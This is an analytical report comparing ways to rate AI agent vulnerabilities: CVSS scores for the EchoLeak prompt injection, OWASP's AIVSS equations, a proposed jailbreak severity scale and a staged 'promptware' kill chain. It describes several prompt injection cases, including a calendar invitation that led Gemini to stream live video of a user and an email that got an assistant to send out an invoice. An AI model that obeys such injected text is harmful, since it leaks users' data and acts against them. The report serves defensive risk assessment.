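Each value in version 3.1 has a numerical weight. FIRST combines the weights for exploitability by multiplying them:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Both assessors gave EchoLeak the same four answers, so both reach the same result:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

To calculate impact, CVSS weights each of the three kinds of damage at 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low and 0 for None. Microsoft's answers give 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0), or about 0.657. The formula for a changed Scope converts this to an impact of 4.72, adds the exploitability, and multiplies the total by 1.08. The result, 9.29, rounds up to 9.3. The database's answers give an impact of 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Adding the exploitability gives just under 7.5, with no further multiplication because Scope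 is unchanged.

Attack Complexity has a weight of 0.77 for Low and 0.44 for High, so moving from Low to High multiplies exploitability by 0.44/0.77, or about 0.57. For EchoLeak, this lowers exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22 and Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5. The database's score is also 7.5, but this is a coincidence, because that score, like Microsoft's original, uses Low.

The same formula shows how much depends on the answers that an analyst could reasonably change:

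| Change to Microsoft's answers | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.3 | Critical |
| Integrity: None | 8.6 | High |
| Scope: Unchanged | 8.2 | High |
| User Interaction: Required | 8.2 | High |
| Attack Complexity: High | 7.5 | High |
| User Interaction: Required; Attack Complexity: High | 6.9 | Medium |
| All four changes | 5.3 | Medium |

Every row in this table is consistent with a correct reading of the specification, although the last row depends on resolving four debatable questions in the same direction.

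FIRST's working group assigned metric values to real vulnerabilities, sorted them into severity groups, and worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its results matched, so the weights are not probabilities. The working group accepted deviations of up to 0.5. In its own example, a combination of metric values meant to rate as high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, so even EchoLeak's critical label is less certain than it looks.

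This also explains why the formula can't be adapted to include a success rate. The weight of 0.44 reflects how experts ranked ordinary flaws that were awkward to exploit. Whether Copilot had obeyed one email in two or one in two thousand, an analyst could at most have chosen High and lowered the score by 1.8 points.

### What happens across many attacks

Two studies have scored larger collections of AI attacks with CVSS, and their results for prompt injection differ widely. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) covers 56 attacks from the research literature, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and the poisoning of training data. Three language models of the time proposed values for each metric, and the researchers averaged the answers and checked the reasoning. The eight prompt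 injections scored between 5.9 and 9.3, with an average of 7.1, which CVSS rates as high.

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) scored skills, packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent new abilities. A language model read each skill and chose its CVSS 4.0 values, and the score was then calculated from them with the standard arithmetic. Nineteen malicious skills that relied on prompt injection averaged 3.57, which is low, and skills that exposed data averaged only 1.84.

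Hossain and colleagues attribute the low scores to CVSS itself, which has no metric for how easily text can hijack an agent. That may be part of the explanation, but there are two others. A malicious skill is an attack somebody has already built, whereas CVSS describes a flaw an attacker might use, so some of the CVSS questions have no natural answer. The scores also depend heavily on which model is the judge. On the project's public leaderboard, the average CVSS score was 0.52 with Mixtral-8x7B as the judge and 3.35 with Llama-3.1-70B, though they may not have judged the same skills. In one case the judge marked a skill as "Attacked", the value for flaws with reported attacks or ready-made attack tools, although it had only read the skill's files. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a careful human analyst would underrate prompt injection.

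Mansour Bahar and Wazan criticise CVSS for a different reason. They find that most of its metrics hardly vary across AI attacks, so they can't help rank them. Attack Vector, for example, was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because attacks that are alike in some respect, such as all arriving over the internet, should get the same value on the metric that measures it.

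A more serious problem is that the study's prompt injection scores split into severity bands by Attack Complexity, the metric with the least guidance for attacks that work by chance. The five attacks rated High complexity all came out as medium severity, and the three rated Low came out as high or critical. The study scored indirect injection at 5.9, with High complexity, a required user action and an unchanged Scope. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, also an indirect injection, at 9.3, with Low complexity, no required user action and a changed Scope. The damage ratings carry equal weight in both scores, so those three metrics account for the whole gap of 3.4 points. Some of the gap may be justified, because the study scored a general technique and Microsoft scored a flaw in a particular product.

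The 2024 scores warrant caution. The researchers checked the models by having them score nine older software flaws, and the CVSS answers matched the official ones exactly for seven. But the official answers were already public, so the models may have seen them in training. Elsewhere in the study, one model gave two attacks identical ratings until the researchers asked it for distinct ones. The researchers recommend adding success rates to future scoring systems, but admit these are hard to measure.

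In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) reply that the lack of variation comes from scoring each attack in isolation. They model a hospital assistant as a set of attack trees, diagrams that connect an attacker's goal to the steps that could achieve it. Each step gets a CVSS 3.1 exploitability score, usually borrowed from a similar known software flaw. They use the easiest step's score when the attacker has a choice of steps, and the hardest step's score when several steps are all necessary. They score impact only once, at the goal.

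In the worked example, the attacker can gain a foothold in two ways, with exploitability scores of 2.8 and 1.6, and must then carry out an injection that scores 2.1. The foothold step gets the score of the easier option, 2.8. The injection is harder, so the whole path scores 2.1. The attack ends in a serious loss of confidentiality, which brings the final score to 5.7.

This is a sensible way to compare places where a defence might help. Requiring a human to approve each action, for instance, changes User Interaction from None to Required, which lowers the score of any path on which that step is then the hardest. But scoring a path by its hardest step doesn't solve the problem of chance. If two necessary steps each work half the time, independently of each other, the attack works a quarter of the time, but this method treats it as being as likely as either step alone. Nagaraja and Bahsi also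 fix Scope as Unchanged throughout, because they consider all the harm to occur within the assistant's own security domain. That keeps their scores comparable, but it removes one of the two questions on which Microsoft and the US database disagreed.

### Disagreement over ordinary flaws

Analysts also disagree about ordinary software, so not all of this disagreement is due to agents. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that they applied certain metrics inconsistently, even to some of the most widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings from before. Most of those surveyed knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful.

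The 1.8-point gap over EchoLeak therefore does not prove that CVSS fails on AI. Scope depends on where one security authority ends and another begins, which can be just as hard to decide for a web server and its database. Agents do add some difficulties. Repeating the same request to an agent can produce a different result each time, and an agent may read a stranger's message because its user asked an unrelated question. Both are rare in ordinary software. To find out how much these difficulties add to the usual disagreement over scores, researchers would need the same analysts to score both agent flaws and ordinary flaws.

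### Replies in defence of CVSS

The base score already accounts for an attack's reliability to some extent, though with only two values, because FIRST's definition of Low complexity includes repeatable success. FIRST can argue that the base score was never meant to measure risk, so how often an attack works belongs in a later calculation, along with the number of customers and the value of their data. That argument holds for the number of customers but is less convincing for reliability, which the base score already partly covers.

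Exploit Code Maturity, an optional temporal metric in CVSS version 3.1, comes closer to a scale of reliability than anything in the base score. It distinguishes among code that works in every situation, code that works in most situations, and code that may need substantial changes, but its lowest value reduces the score by only 9%. Version 4.0 replaced it with a metric based on whether anyone has reported attacks or published the means to carry them out, which does not grade how well an exploit works.

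Microsoft filled in the temporal metrics for EchoLeak. It recorded that exploit code was unavailable or theoretical, that an official fix existed, and that the flaw was confirmed. These values lower the base score of 9.3 (critical) to 8.1 (high). The record still displays 9.3, as most would, since FIRST says it is typical to publish only the base metrics.

The environmental metrics, which customers fill in, can change a score much more. A law firm that would suffer catastrophic harm from a leak can raise the database's 7.5 for EchoLeak to 9.3 by setting its confidentiality requirement to High, while a bakery that would hardly notice the loss can lower the score to 5.7 by choosing Low. Either setting moves the score by 1.8 points, as much as the gap between Microsoft's score and the database's. A customer who has stopped the agent from sending anything outside the company can lower the impact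 as well. FIRST intends customers to make these adjustments, but Ana won't, and a customer of a hosted assistant may not know which defences the vendor runs or how often an attack gets past them.

CVSS works best when an injection leads to a plain breach of access control. In the GitLab case, for example, an analyst can establish who had permission to read the private issue and what the attacker gained, much as with a missing check in ordinary code. Even for EchoLeak, Microsoft and the database gave the same answer to six of the eight questions, including the one about stolen information. The score is much less reliable when the outcome is clear but the attack succeeds only occasionally. OWASP's AIVSS has the same weakness because it starts from a CVSS score.

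## Using scoring systems written for agents

AIVSS adds points to a CVSS score based on what the affected agent can do. OWASP presented a draft in November 2025 and expected to finish version 1.0 the following year, according to AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026), and that still appeared to be the latest version in early December.

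OWASP justifies the extra points with an example. An attacker who finds an SQL injection flaw in a reporting tool can read the database behind it. If an agent has the same flaw, it might read the database, work out what the data mean and email them to a competitor. The agent does work that the attacker would otherwise have to do, which OWASP calls amplification.

### The ten factors

An analyst rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. A rating of 0.5 means the agent has the characteristic in a limited form. The last column gives plausible ratings for Ana's assistant.

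| Factor | 0 if the agent... | 1 if the agent... | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | needs a person's approval for every action | acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | has no outside tools, or can only read | has broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account | 0.5 |
| Language | accepts only structured input | plans and uses tools in response to ordinary language | 1 |
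| Context | ignores its surroundings | acts on broad information about its surroundings | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | always responds to the same input in the same way | varies widely and has weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | leaves a full record of how it reached a decision | leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | remembers nothing | keeps memories from one session to the next | 0 |
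| Identity | always uses one fixed account | can take on other roles or cross between customers | 0 |
| Multi-agent | works alone | coordinates with many other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | cannot change itself | can alter its tools or write and run code | 0 |

The total for Ana's assistant is 4.5. It gets a 1 for Autonomy because it sends mail without asking her, and 0.5 for Tools because it can only read and send mail. The Opacity rating is a guess, as it would be for any outside finder, because only the vendor knows how much the logs record.

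In its examples, OWASP counts a factor only as far as it matters to the flaw being scored. An agent that attackers reach through a compromised code library gets 0 for Language, even if users talk to it in plain English, because language plays no part in the attack.

### The two equations

The analyst uses the total to calculate an uplift, and then the final score:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

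AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the difference between the maximum score of 10 and the CVSS score. The factors determine how much of that difference the uplift adds. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP recommends a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1.00 unless the analyst has evidence for another value.

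The CVSS score must come from version 4.0, which rules out both published scores for EchoLeak. Ana's flaw scores 5.3 under version 4.0 if the stranger gets one invoice, her daily request for a summary counts as Passive interaction, and the analyst treats her mail and her assistant as one system. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 2.05. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.4, which raises the flaw from medium to high severity.

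OWASP works through ten invented scenarios, one for each of what it considers the core security risks of agents. In the one for goal manipulation, an attacker uses a series of prompts to shift the goal of an online assistant little by little. The assistant starts to give inaccurate answers, and the monitoring software doesn't notice. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factor total is 6.5:

Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

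AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, or 7.1 after rounding

In the scenario for tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to a public-facing agent that can run code, and the agent infects the company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor total is 9.0:

Uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

AIVSS score = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.92, or 9.9 after rounding

The second agent is much more powerful, but its uplift is only about a tenth as large because a CVSS score of 9.4 can rise by at most 0.6 before it reaches the maximum of 10.

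### How the scores bunch together

The next table lists all ten scenarios. OWASP assumes weak or absent defences in all of them, so the last column shows each score recalculated with the strongest mitigation the system allows.

| Risk | CVSS 4.0 | Factor total | AIVSS | AIVSS with strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
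| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

CVSS rates three of these ten flaws critical, three high, three medium and one low. AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 7.3 points under CVSS to 2.9 under AIVSS.

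The equations make high scores hard to avoid. When an exploit exists, even the lowest factor total in the table, 6.5, closes 63% of the gap between a flaw's CVSS score and 10. In such an agent, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is rated at least high. Taken literally, the formula would give 6.3 even to a flaw that does no damage and so has a CVSS score of 0.

OWASP's scores may be high partly because it chose serious risks in powerful, undefended agents. An agent that can only read, and that asks for approval before it acts, would have a lower total and a smaller uplift. But Ana's assistant is a fairly modest product, and any flaw in it that scored 4.6 or more under CVSS would still be rated high.

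According to OWASP, amplification can "significantly reshuffle" the order of a list of flaws, and teams should follow the AIVSS order when they decide what to repair. In OWASP's own scenarios, only one pair changes places. Cascading failures score lower than identity impersonation before amplification (7.1 against 7.4) and slightly higher after it (9.4 against 9.3). OWASP also advises users to treat differences within a severity level as meaningless, and both of these flaws are rated critical. A team that took this advice would have seven equally urgent problems, compared with three under CVSS.

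### What a defence is worth

The strongest mitigation lowers a score by a third. OWASP sets this limit because even tested defences cannot cover everything an agent might do. That is a good reason to distrust a filter or a model trained to resist injection, but it is less convincing for a restriction enforced by ordinary code. Suppose Ana's vendor blocked the mail program from sending anything to a new address until she approved it, and showed that the check could not be skipped. The stranger would get nothing without her consent, but the mitigation factor would only lower the score from 7.4 to 4.9. To lower it further, the analyst would also have to reduce the CVSS score or the factor ratings.

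Because the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, it also limits the severity rating a flaw can receive. With strong mitigation, no flaw can score above 6.7, so all are rated medium or lower. With partial mitigation, the limit is 8.3, which rules out a critical rating. A vendor that wants to avoid a critical rating therefore only has to argue successfully that its defences count as partial mitigation.

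OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the final score, but its equations can produce a lower one. When defences are strong, tool misuse falls from a CVSS score of 9.4 to a final score of 6.6. With equally strong defences, goal manipulation still scores more than twice its CVSS score of 2.1.

### Unreliable attacks can score higher

Non-determinism raises an AIVSS score, although an unpredictable agent is usually harder to attack. Ana's assistant gets a 1 for this factor because it acts on one malicious email in fifty. If a new model made it obey every malicious email, the attack would be fifty times more reliable, but the assistant would get a 0 because its behavior would be predictable. Its AIVSS score would fall from 7.4 (high) to 6.9 (medium).

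An analyst can prevent this by recording the unreliability in the CVSS score. Setting Attack Requirements to Present for the original assistant gives it a CVSS score of 2.3 and an AIVSS score of 5.7. Changing to a fully obedient model then raises the AIVSS score to 6.9, as it should. All ten of OWASP's scenarios instead set Attack Requirements to None, including the seven with the highest rating for non-determinism.

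OWASP justifies the non-determinism factor by saying that a flaw in an agent may appear only under certain chance conditions, so analysts should think about probability instead of exploitability. The equations don't include a probability, though, so an analyst who had measured a success rate couldn't enter it. A better argument for the factor is that a vendor can't be sure an unpredictable agent is safe just because it passed a test. But that is a reason to be less confident in any score, high or low. In the goal-manipulation scenario, non-determinism adds about 0.8 points, and without it the flaw would be rated medium.

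A different problem with the threat multiplier is that confirmed attacks raise a score hardly any more than a demonstrated exploit does, whereas an unreported flaw gets about half that uplift. Goal manipulation would score 4.7 with no known exploit, 7.1 with a demonstrated one and 7.2 with real attacks. OWASP argues that a prompt injection is often plain text that anyone can reuse, and that attackers can have AI systems turn a written description into a working attack. Both points are reasonable and support treating a published demonstration as urgent, but they don't show that attackers will exploit every demonstrated flaw. A customer with a long list of repairs has good reason to fix the flaws under attack first.

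### Errors in the starting score

The goal-manipulation scenario matters more than the others because OWASP uses it to show that a low CVSS score can hide a serious risk. But the low score depends on a questionable rating for User Interaction. OWASP rates it as Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", while under FIRST's definition the attacker's own typing doesn't count as user interaction.

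If nobody else has to take part, the right value is None, and FIRST's calculation gives a CVSS score of 6.3 instead of 2.1. The AIVSS score would then be 8.6 and the uplift 2.3 instead of 5.0, which would mean that most of the hidden risk was a mistake in the CVSS score. If the harm arises only when another customer asks the assistant something, Passive would be defensible and the CVSS score would be 2.3. OWASP doesn't specify who receives the inaccurate answers, so either reading is possible.

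The tool-misuse scenario also sets User Interaction to Active, without explanation, although the attacker enters the instructions directly. If it were set to None, the scenario's CVSS score would be 10.0, the maximum, and the ten factors could not raise it.

The factor ratings are also open to dispute. In the goal-manipulation scenario, the assistant gets a 1 for Self-modification because its goal changes during the conversation. Under OWASP's own definitions, that rating is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its prompts or settings gets 0.5. With a 0.5, the final score would be 6.7, which is medium.

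### Counting the same danger twice

OWASP tells analysts to base the CVSS 4.0 ratings for damage to other systems on everything a hijacked agent could reach through its tools and other agents. The Tools and Multi-agent factors then add points for much the same reach. In the tool-misuse scenario, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS score and also gives the agent a score of 1 for Multi-agent.

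The water-treatment scenario, listed in the table as critical systems interaction, is weaker evidence of the need for AIVSS than it first appears. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds an agent false data, and the agent shuts off a city's water. CVSS gives this 6.9, a medium score that is far too low for such an outcome, and AIVSS raises it to 9.2. But OWASP rated the damage to other systems as None, even though it also describes the agent as working with downstream physical infrastructure. An analyst who counted the pumps and pipes as separate systems would have started from a higher CVSS score.

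The equations also give all ten factors equal weight. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each risk, but the calculation doesn't use these lists. Opacity, Persistence and Self-modification are not on the list for goal manipulation, yet they account for 3.0 of that scenario's 6.5 points. Opacity has the maximum rating in every scenario, so it raises all the scores without helping to distinguish them.

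AIVSS is a poor way for a vendor to rank flaws within a single agent. If the factors and multipliers are the same for each flaw, the flaws rank in the same order as under CVSS, with smaller gaps between scores. The ten ratings are more useful for comparing agents. A company that runs forty agents could use the totals to find the ones that act alone, have powerful tools and leave poor records.

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends fixing the problem by restricting the agent, for instance by removing tools, shortening its memory or requiring more human approval. This suits Ana's vendor, which can take away the assistant's permission to send mail. It helps less in the goal-manipulation scenario, where the assistant has no relevant tools to remove. If its owner erased its memory and required approval for every action, the score would fall only from 7.1 to 5.9.

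### OWASP's caveats and the missing test

OWASP describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, so OWASP warns against averaging scores. It also warns that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS scores, although AIVSS uses the CVSS severity levels.

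OWASP does count differences that cross from one level into another, such as 6.8 against 7.2. But half a point in one factor is a weak basis for that distinction. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.3, changing a single factor by 0.5 moves the result by about 0.2, which is enough to turn a 6.9 into a 7.1.

AIVSS lets strong defences reduce a score by at most one third, but this limit is provisional. OWASP's contributors agreed on it while designing the system, and they plan to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. The chapters that set out the method support it with reasoning and invented scenarios, and don't compare the scores with real attacks. A useful test would score a large set of agent flaws before anyone knew which ones attackers would use, then check whether AIVSS predicted the attacks better than CVSS alone. Until somebody reports that it does, a rater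 has no good reason to treat an AIVSS score of 9.2 as better evidence of danger than the CVSS score of 6.9 it is based on.

### A separate scale for jailbreaks

AI companies have also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, following a dispute over one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way past them, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

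People disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says it apparently gave researchers information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the results as routine defensive work and reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers often face such disputes, because laboratories listen to their reports but contest the severity.

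The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and on the same day Anthropic proposed a common scale. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its models for defensive security work. The proposal has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
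- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A fuller draft followed within days, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 4 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. In this draft, Anthropic adds up the four ratings to assign one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each intended to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other ratings. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today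 because every scanner can already detect the flaw.

The draft handles unreliable attacks more sensibly than AIVSS does. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries gets a low rating for ease of weaponization, and one that works on the first or second attempt gets a high one. The total also sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise it, for example when no repair is likely soon, but may not lower it. This gives an outside finder some protection from a company that wants a lower rating, though the company can still dispute the four individual ratings.

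The scale is still a proposal. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the Forum adopted Anthropic's draft.

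Anthropic's scale measures how much a model helps the person misusing it, so it doesn't fit the stranger's email or EchoLeak. The stranger wanted Ana's invoice and learned nothing about hacking from her assistant, so capability gain would be zero and the theft would be rated informational. EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored at 9.3, would probably get the same rating. The scale has no criterion for whose data an attacker can reach, what the agent has permission to do, or whether the victim had any chance to prevent the attack.

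Two of the jailbreak scale's criteria, discoverability and ease of weaponization, would still help someone rate an agent flaw, because they apply to an injected email much as they do to a jailbreak. An outsider may also need a jailbreak as one step in hijacking an agent. If someone hijacked a coding agent and used it to attack other companies, both kinds of scale could apply in full. The jailbreak scale would rate the expertise the attacker gained from the model, and CVSS or AIVSS would rate the harm to the agent's owner and the other companies.

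## Breaking an attack into stages

A kill chain describes an attack as a sequence of stages, each of which a defender can try to interrupt. At each stage, a rater asks what the attacker has gained, what the product had to permit for that to happen, and which defence could have ended the attack there. This analysis can show Ana's vendor that withholding one permission would have saved her invoice, which an AIVSS score of 7.4 doesn't show.

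The idea of a kill chain comes from US military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into six steps, from finding it to assessing the damage. It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it at the defence company Lockheed Martin to describe intrusions into computer networks. Their seven phases run from researching the target to stealing or damaging its data. They argued that an intruder has to complete every phase, so one working defence is enough to stop the attack. In their example, an intruder made three attempts, at first with an exploit that nobody had seen before. The defenders had no protection against the exploit, but they stopped the attempts at other phases.

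The chain in Ana's case is short. The stranger's email reached the model, and the assistant sent the invoice. This was possible only because the vendor let the assistant read strangers' mail, read Ana's documents, and write to an address she had never used. Removing any one of these permissions would have stopped the theft. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of untrusted content, sensitive data and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", a term Schneier and colleagues cite. A CVSS score may fall when a vendor removes one of the three, but two agents with the same score can need quite different repairs.

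### From five stages to seven

Schneier and colleagues use the word "promptware" for text that makes an application's model carry out an attack, much as malware makes a computer do so. The first version of their paper, dated 14 January 2026, divided such an attack into five stages. The 10 February revision added two more, reconnaissance and command-and-control. The table defines each stage by what the attacker has gained and applies it to Ana's invoice.

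| Stage | What the attacker has gained | The theft of Ana's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text has reached the model | Yes, in the overnight mail |
| Privilege escalation | The model will do things it would normally refuse | Probably not, since the assistant could already send mail |
| Reconnaissance | The attack can make use of what the agent knows about its own tools and data | No |
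| Persistence | The attacker's text will reach the model again | Only if the assistant rereads the email |
| Command and control | The attacker can change the instructions during the attack | No |
| Lateral movement | The attack has spread to another application, device or person | No |
| Actions on objective | The attacker has the data, money or effect they wanted | Yes, one invoice |

Reconnaissance comes later in a promptware attack than in Lockheed Martin's chain, where the intruder studies the target before sending anything. A promptware attacker first hijacks the model, then uses it to find out which tools and services are within reach.

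An attack persists weakly if its text sits in an old email or calendar entry, where it affects the agent only when the agent retrieves it. Persistence is stronger if the text is in the assistant's long-term memory, because it then comes back in every new conversation. A rater should record which form the attacker achieved, because a vendor can remove a malicious email and still leave a poisoned memory.

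A defence stops an attack only if it blocks a stage the attack needs, and several of the stages are optional. This weakens the Lockheed Martin argument that one defence is enough. Schneier and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip or combine stages, and that an attack can advance without command and control. If Ana's vendor erased the assistant's memory every night, it would block the stronger form of persistence, but the stranger would still get the invoice.

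The revised paper also compares about twenty types of defence by the stage they interrupt. Schneier and colleagues found seven types for the final stage, three each for lateral movement and command and control, and none for reconnaissance. Most types, including filters and training, only make an attack less likely to succeed. The few that can rule out a step, such as running an agent's actions inside a sealed environment, tend to restrict what the product can do for its user. A rater who learns that a vendor has a defence at some stage therefore still needs to know whether it can rule out that step or only makes it less likely to succeed.

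### Thirty-six published cases

To show that attacks really do pass through these stages, Schneier and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from 2023 to early 2026. Their abstract gives the number that reached four or more stages as "at least twenty-one", and their breakdown by period adds up to 22:

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
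| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

No case reached six stages. Half of the cases achieved persistence, and 11 achieved lateral movement. Only two achieved command and control through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT in 2024 and one against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. In several others, the injection got the agent to run code, and an ordinary malicious program carried out the rest of the attack.

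Schneier and colleagues see a trend towards longer chains. Cases with at least four stages rose from seven in 2024 to 15 in the latest period, but the total number of cases also rose. Their share grew from 58% to 71%, and that increase would disappear if analysts credited two more of the 2024 attacks with a fourth stage. The change in what agents can do is better evidence for the trend than the counts are. In 2023, an attacker could not have moved from a calendar to a video call if the assistant couldn't open either.

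How the cases were selected matters more than the trend. Schneier and colleagues call them "prominent" but give no search method or inclusion rule. Researchers and security companies mostly publish attacks that worked, and long, dramatic attacks are more likely to become prominent. The 22 cases therefore show that multistage attacks on real products are possible, but not that 61% of attacks get that far, because nobody knows how many attempts failed at the first stage and went unreported.

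Hutchins and colleagues considered it as important to study failed network intrusions as successful ones, and to work out what the intruder would have done next. A vendor with logs of blocked injections could do the same for its own agent, but an outside rater with only published cases can't.

### A calendar invitation to Gemini

One of the best-documented cases is an attack on Google's Gemini assistants. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to their own accounts, with instructions for the assistant in places such as a meeting's title. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a laptop. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title and followed its instructions later in the conversation.

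In one version, the assistant opened the Zoom app on the victim's phone and streamed live video of them to the attacker. Schneier and colleagues count five stages in this attack:

- Initial access came through the invitation.
- Privilege escalation followed when the assistant accepted a role outside its task.
- Persistence was of the weaker form, because the invitation stayed in the calendar but took effect only if the assistant retrieved it.
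- Lateral movement took the attack from the calendar to Zoom.
- The action on objective was the video.

They found no reconnaissance and no command and control.

Breaking the attack into stages reveals a permission that a single score would hide. The step that opened Zoom worked only on Android, where the assistant had permission to open other apps. Someone using Gemini in a web browser could still have received offensive messages or lost calendar entries, but could not have been filmed this way. An earlier stage depends on the calendar's settings, which determine whether a stranger's invitation appears automatically. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the permissive default, so a rater shouldn't give the vendor much credit for the stricter options.

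The study covers 14 outcomes, but Nassi and colleagues did not demonstrate all of them themselves. They relied on another researcher's demonstration of planting disinformation in the assistant's memory, and they inferred that a worm was possible because they had managed to steal email subjects. They rated each outcome with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge, preparation time and opportunity, and how much the victim has to do. A grid combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

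| Outcome | Risk before defences | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Live video of the user; opening windows at home; theft of emails; a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Theft of meeting details; phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages; turning on a boiler; switching lights; locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
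| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 outcomes were rated high or worse without defences, and none were with them. The last column reflects defences that Nassi and colleagues proposed themselves, not Google's repairs. Their proposals included isolating the assistant's components from one another and comparing its behaviour with and without the outside content. Google reported a different list: more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions. The two lists overlap on confirmations. Google also said it had tested its defences by rerunning the original attacks with many variations, but its statement gives no success rates.

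The lower ratings come entirely from lower likelihood, since the harm of being filmed is the same however hard the attack was to arrange. Nassi and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that an attacker facing their defences would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. The assumption is odd because they begin their paper by criticising the industry for believing that such attacks need experts, expensive hardware and inside knowledge. Good defences might make that belief true, but confirming this would require attacking the defended assistant.

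The result is also sensitive to a change in a single score. With the defences in place, the six likelihood scores add up to 7, so they average 1.17, just below the 1.2 upper limit of the "unlikely" category. If the attacker needed only one specialised server instead of a cluster, the equipment score would rise by one point, the average would rise to 1.33, and all six outcomes in the first two rows of the table would return to high.

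### Why the number of stages is not a rating

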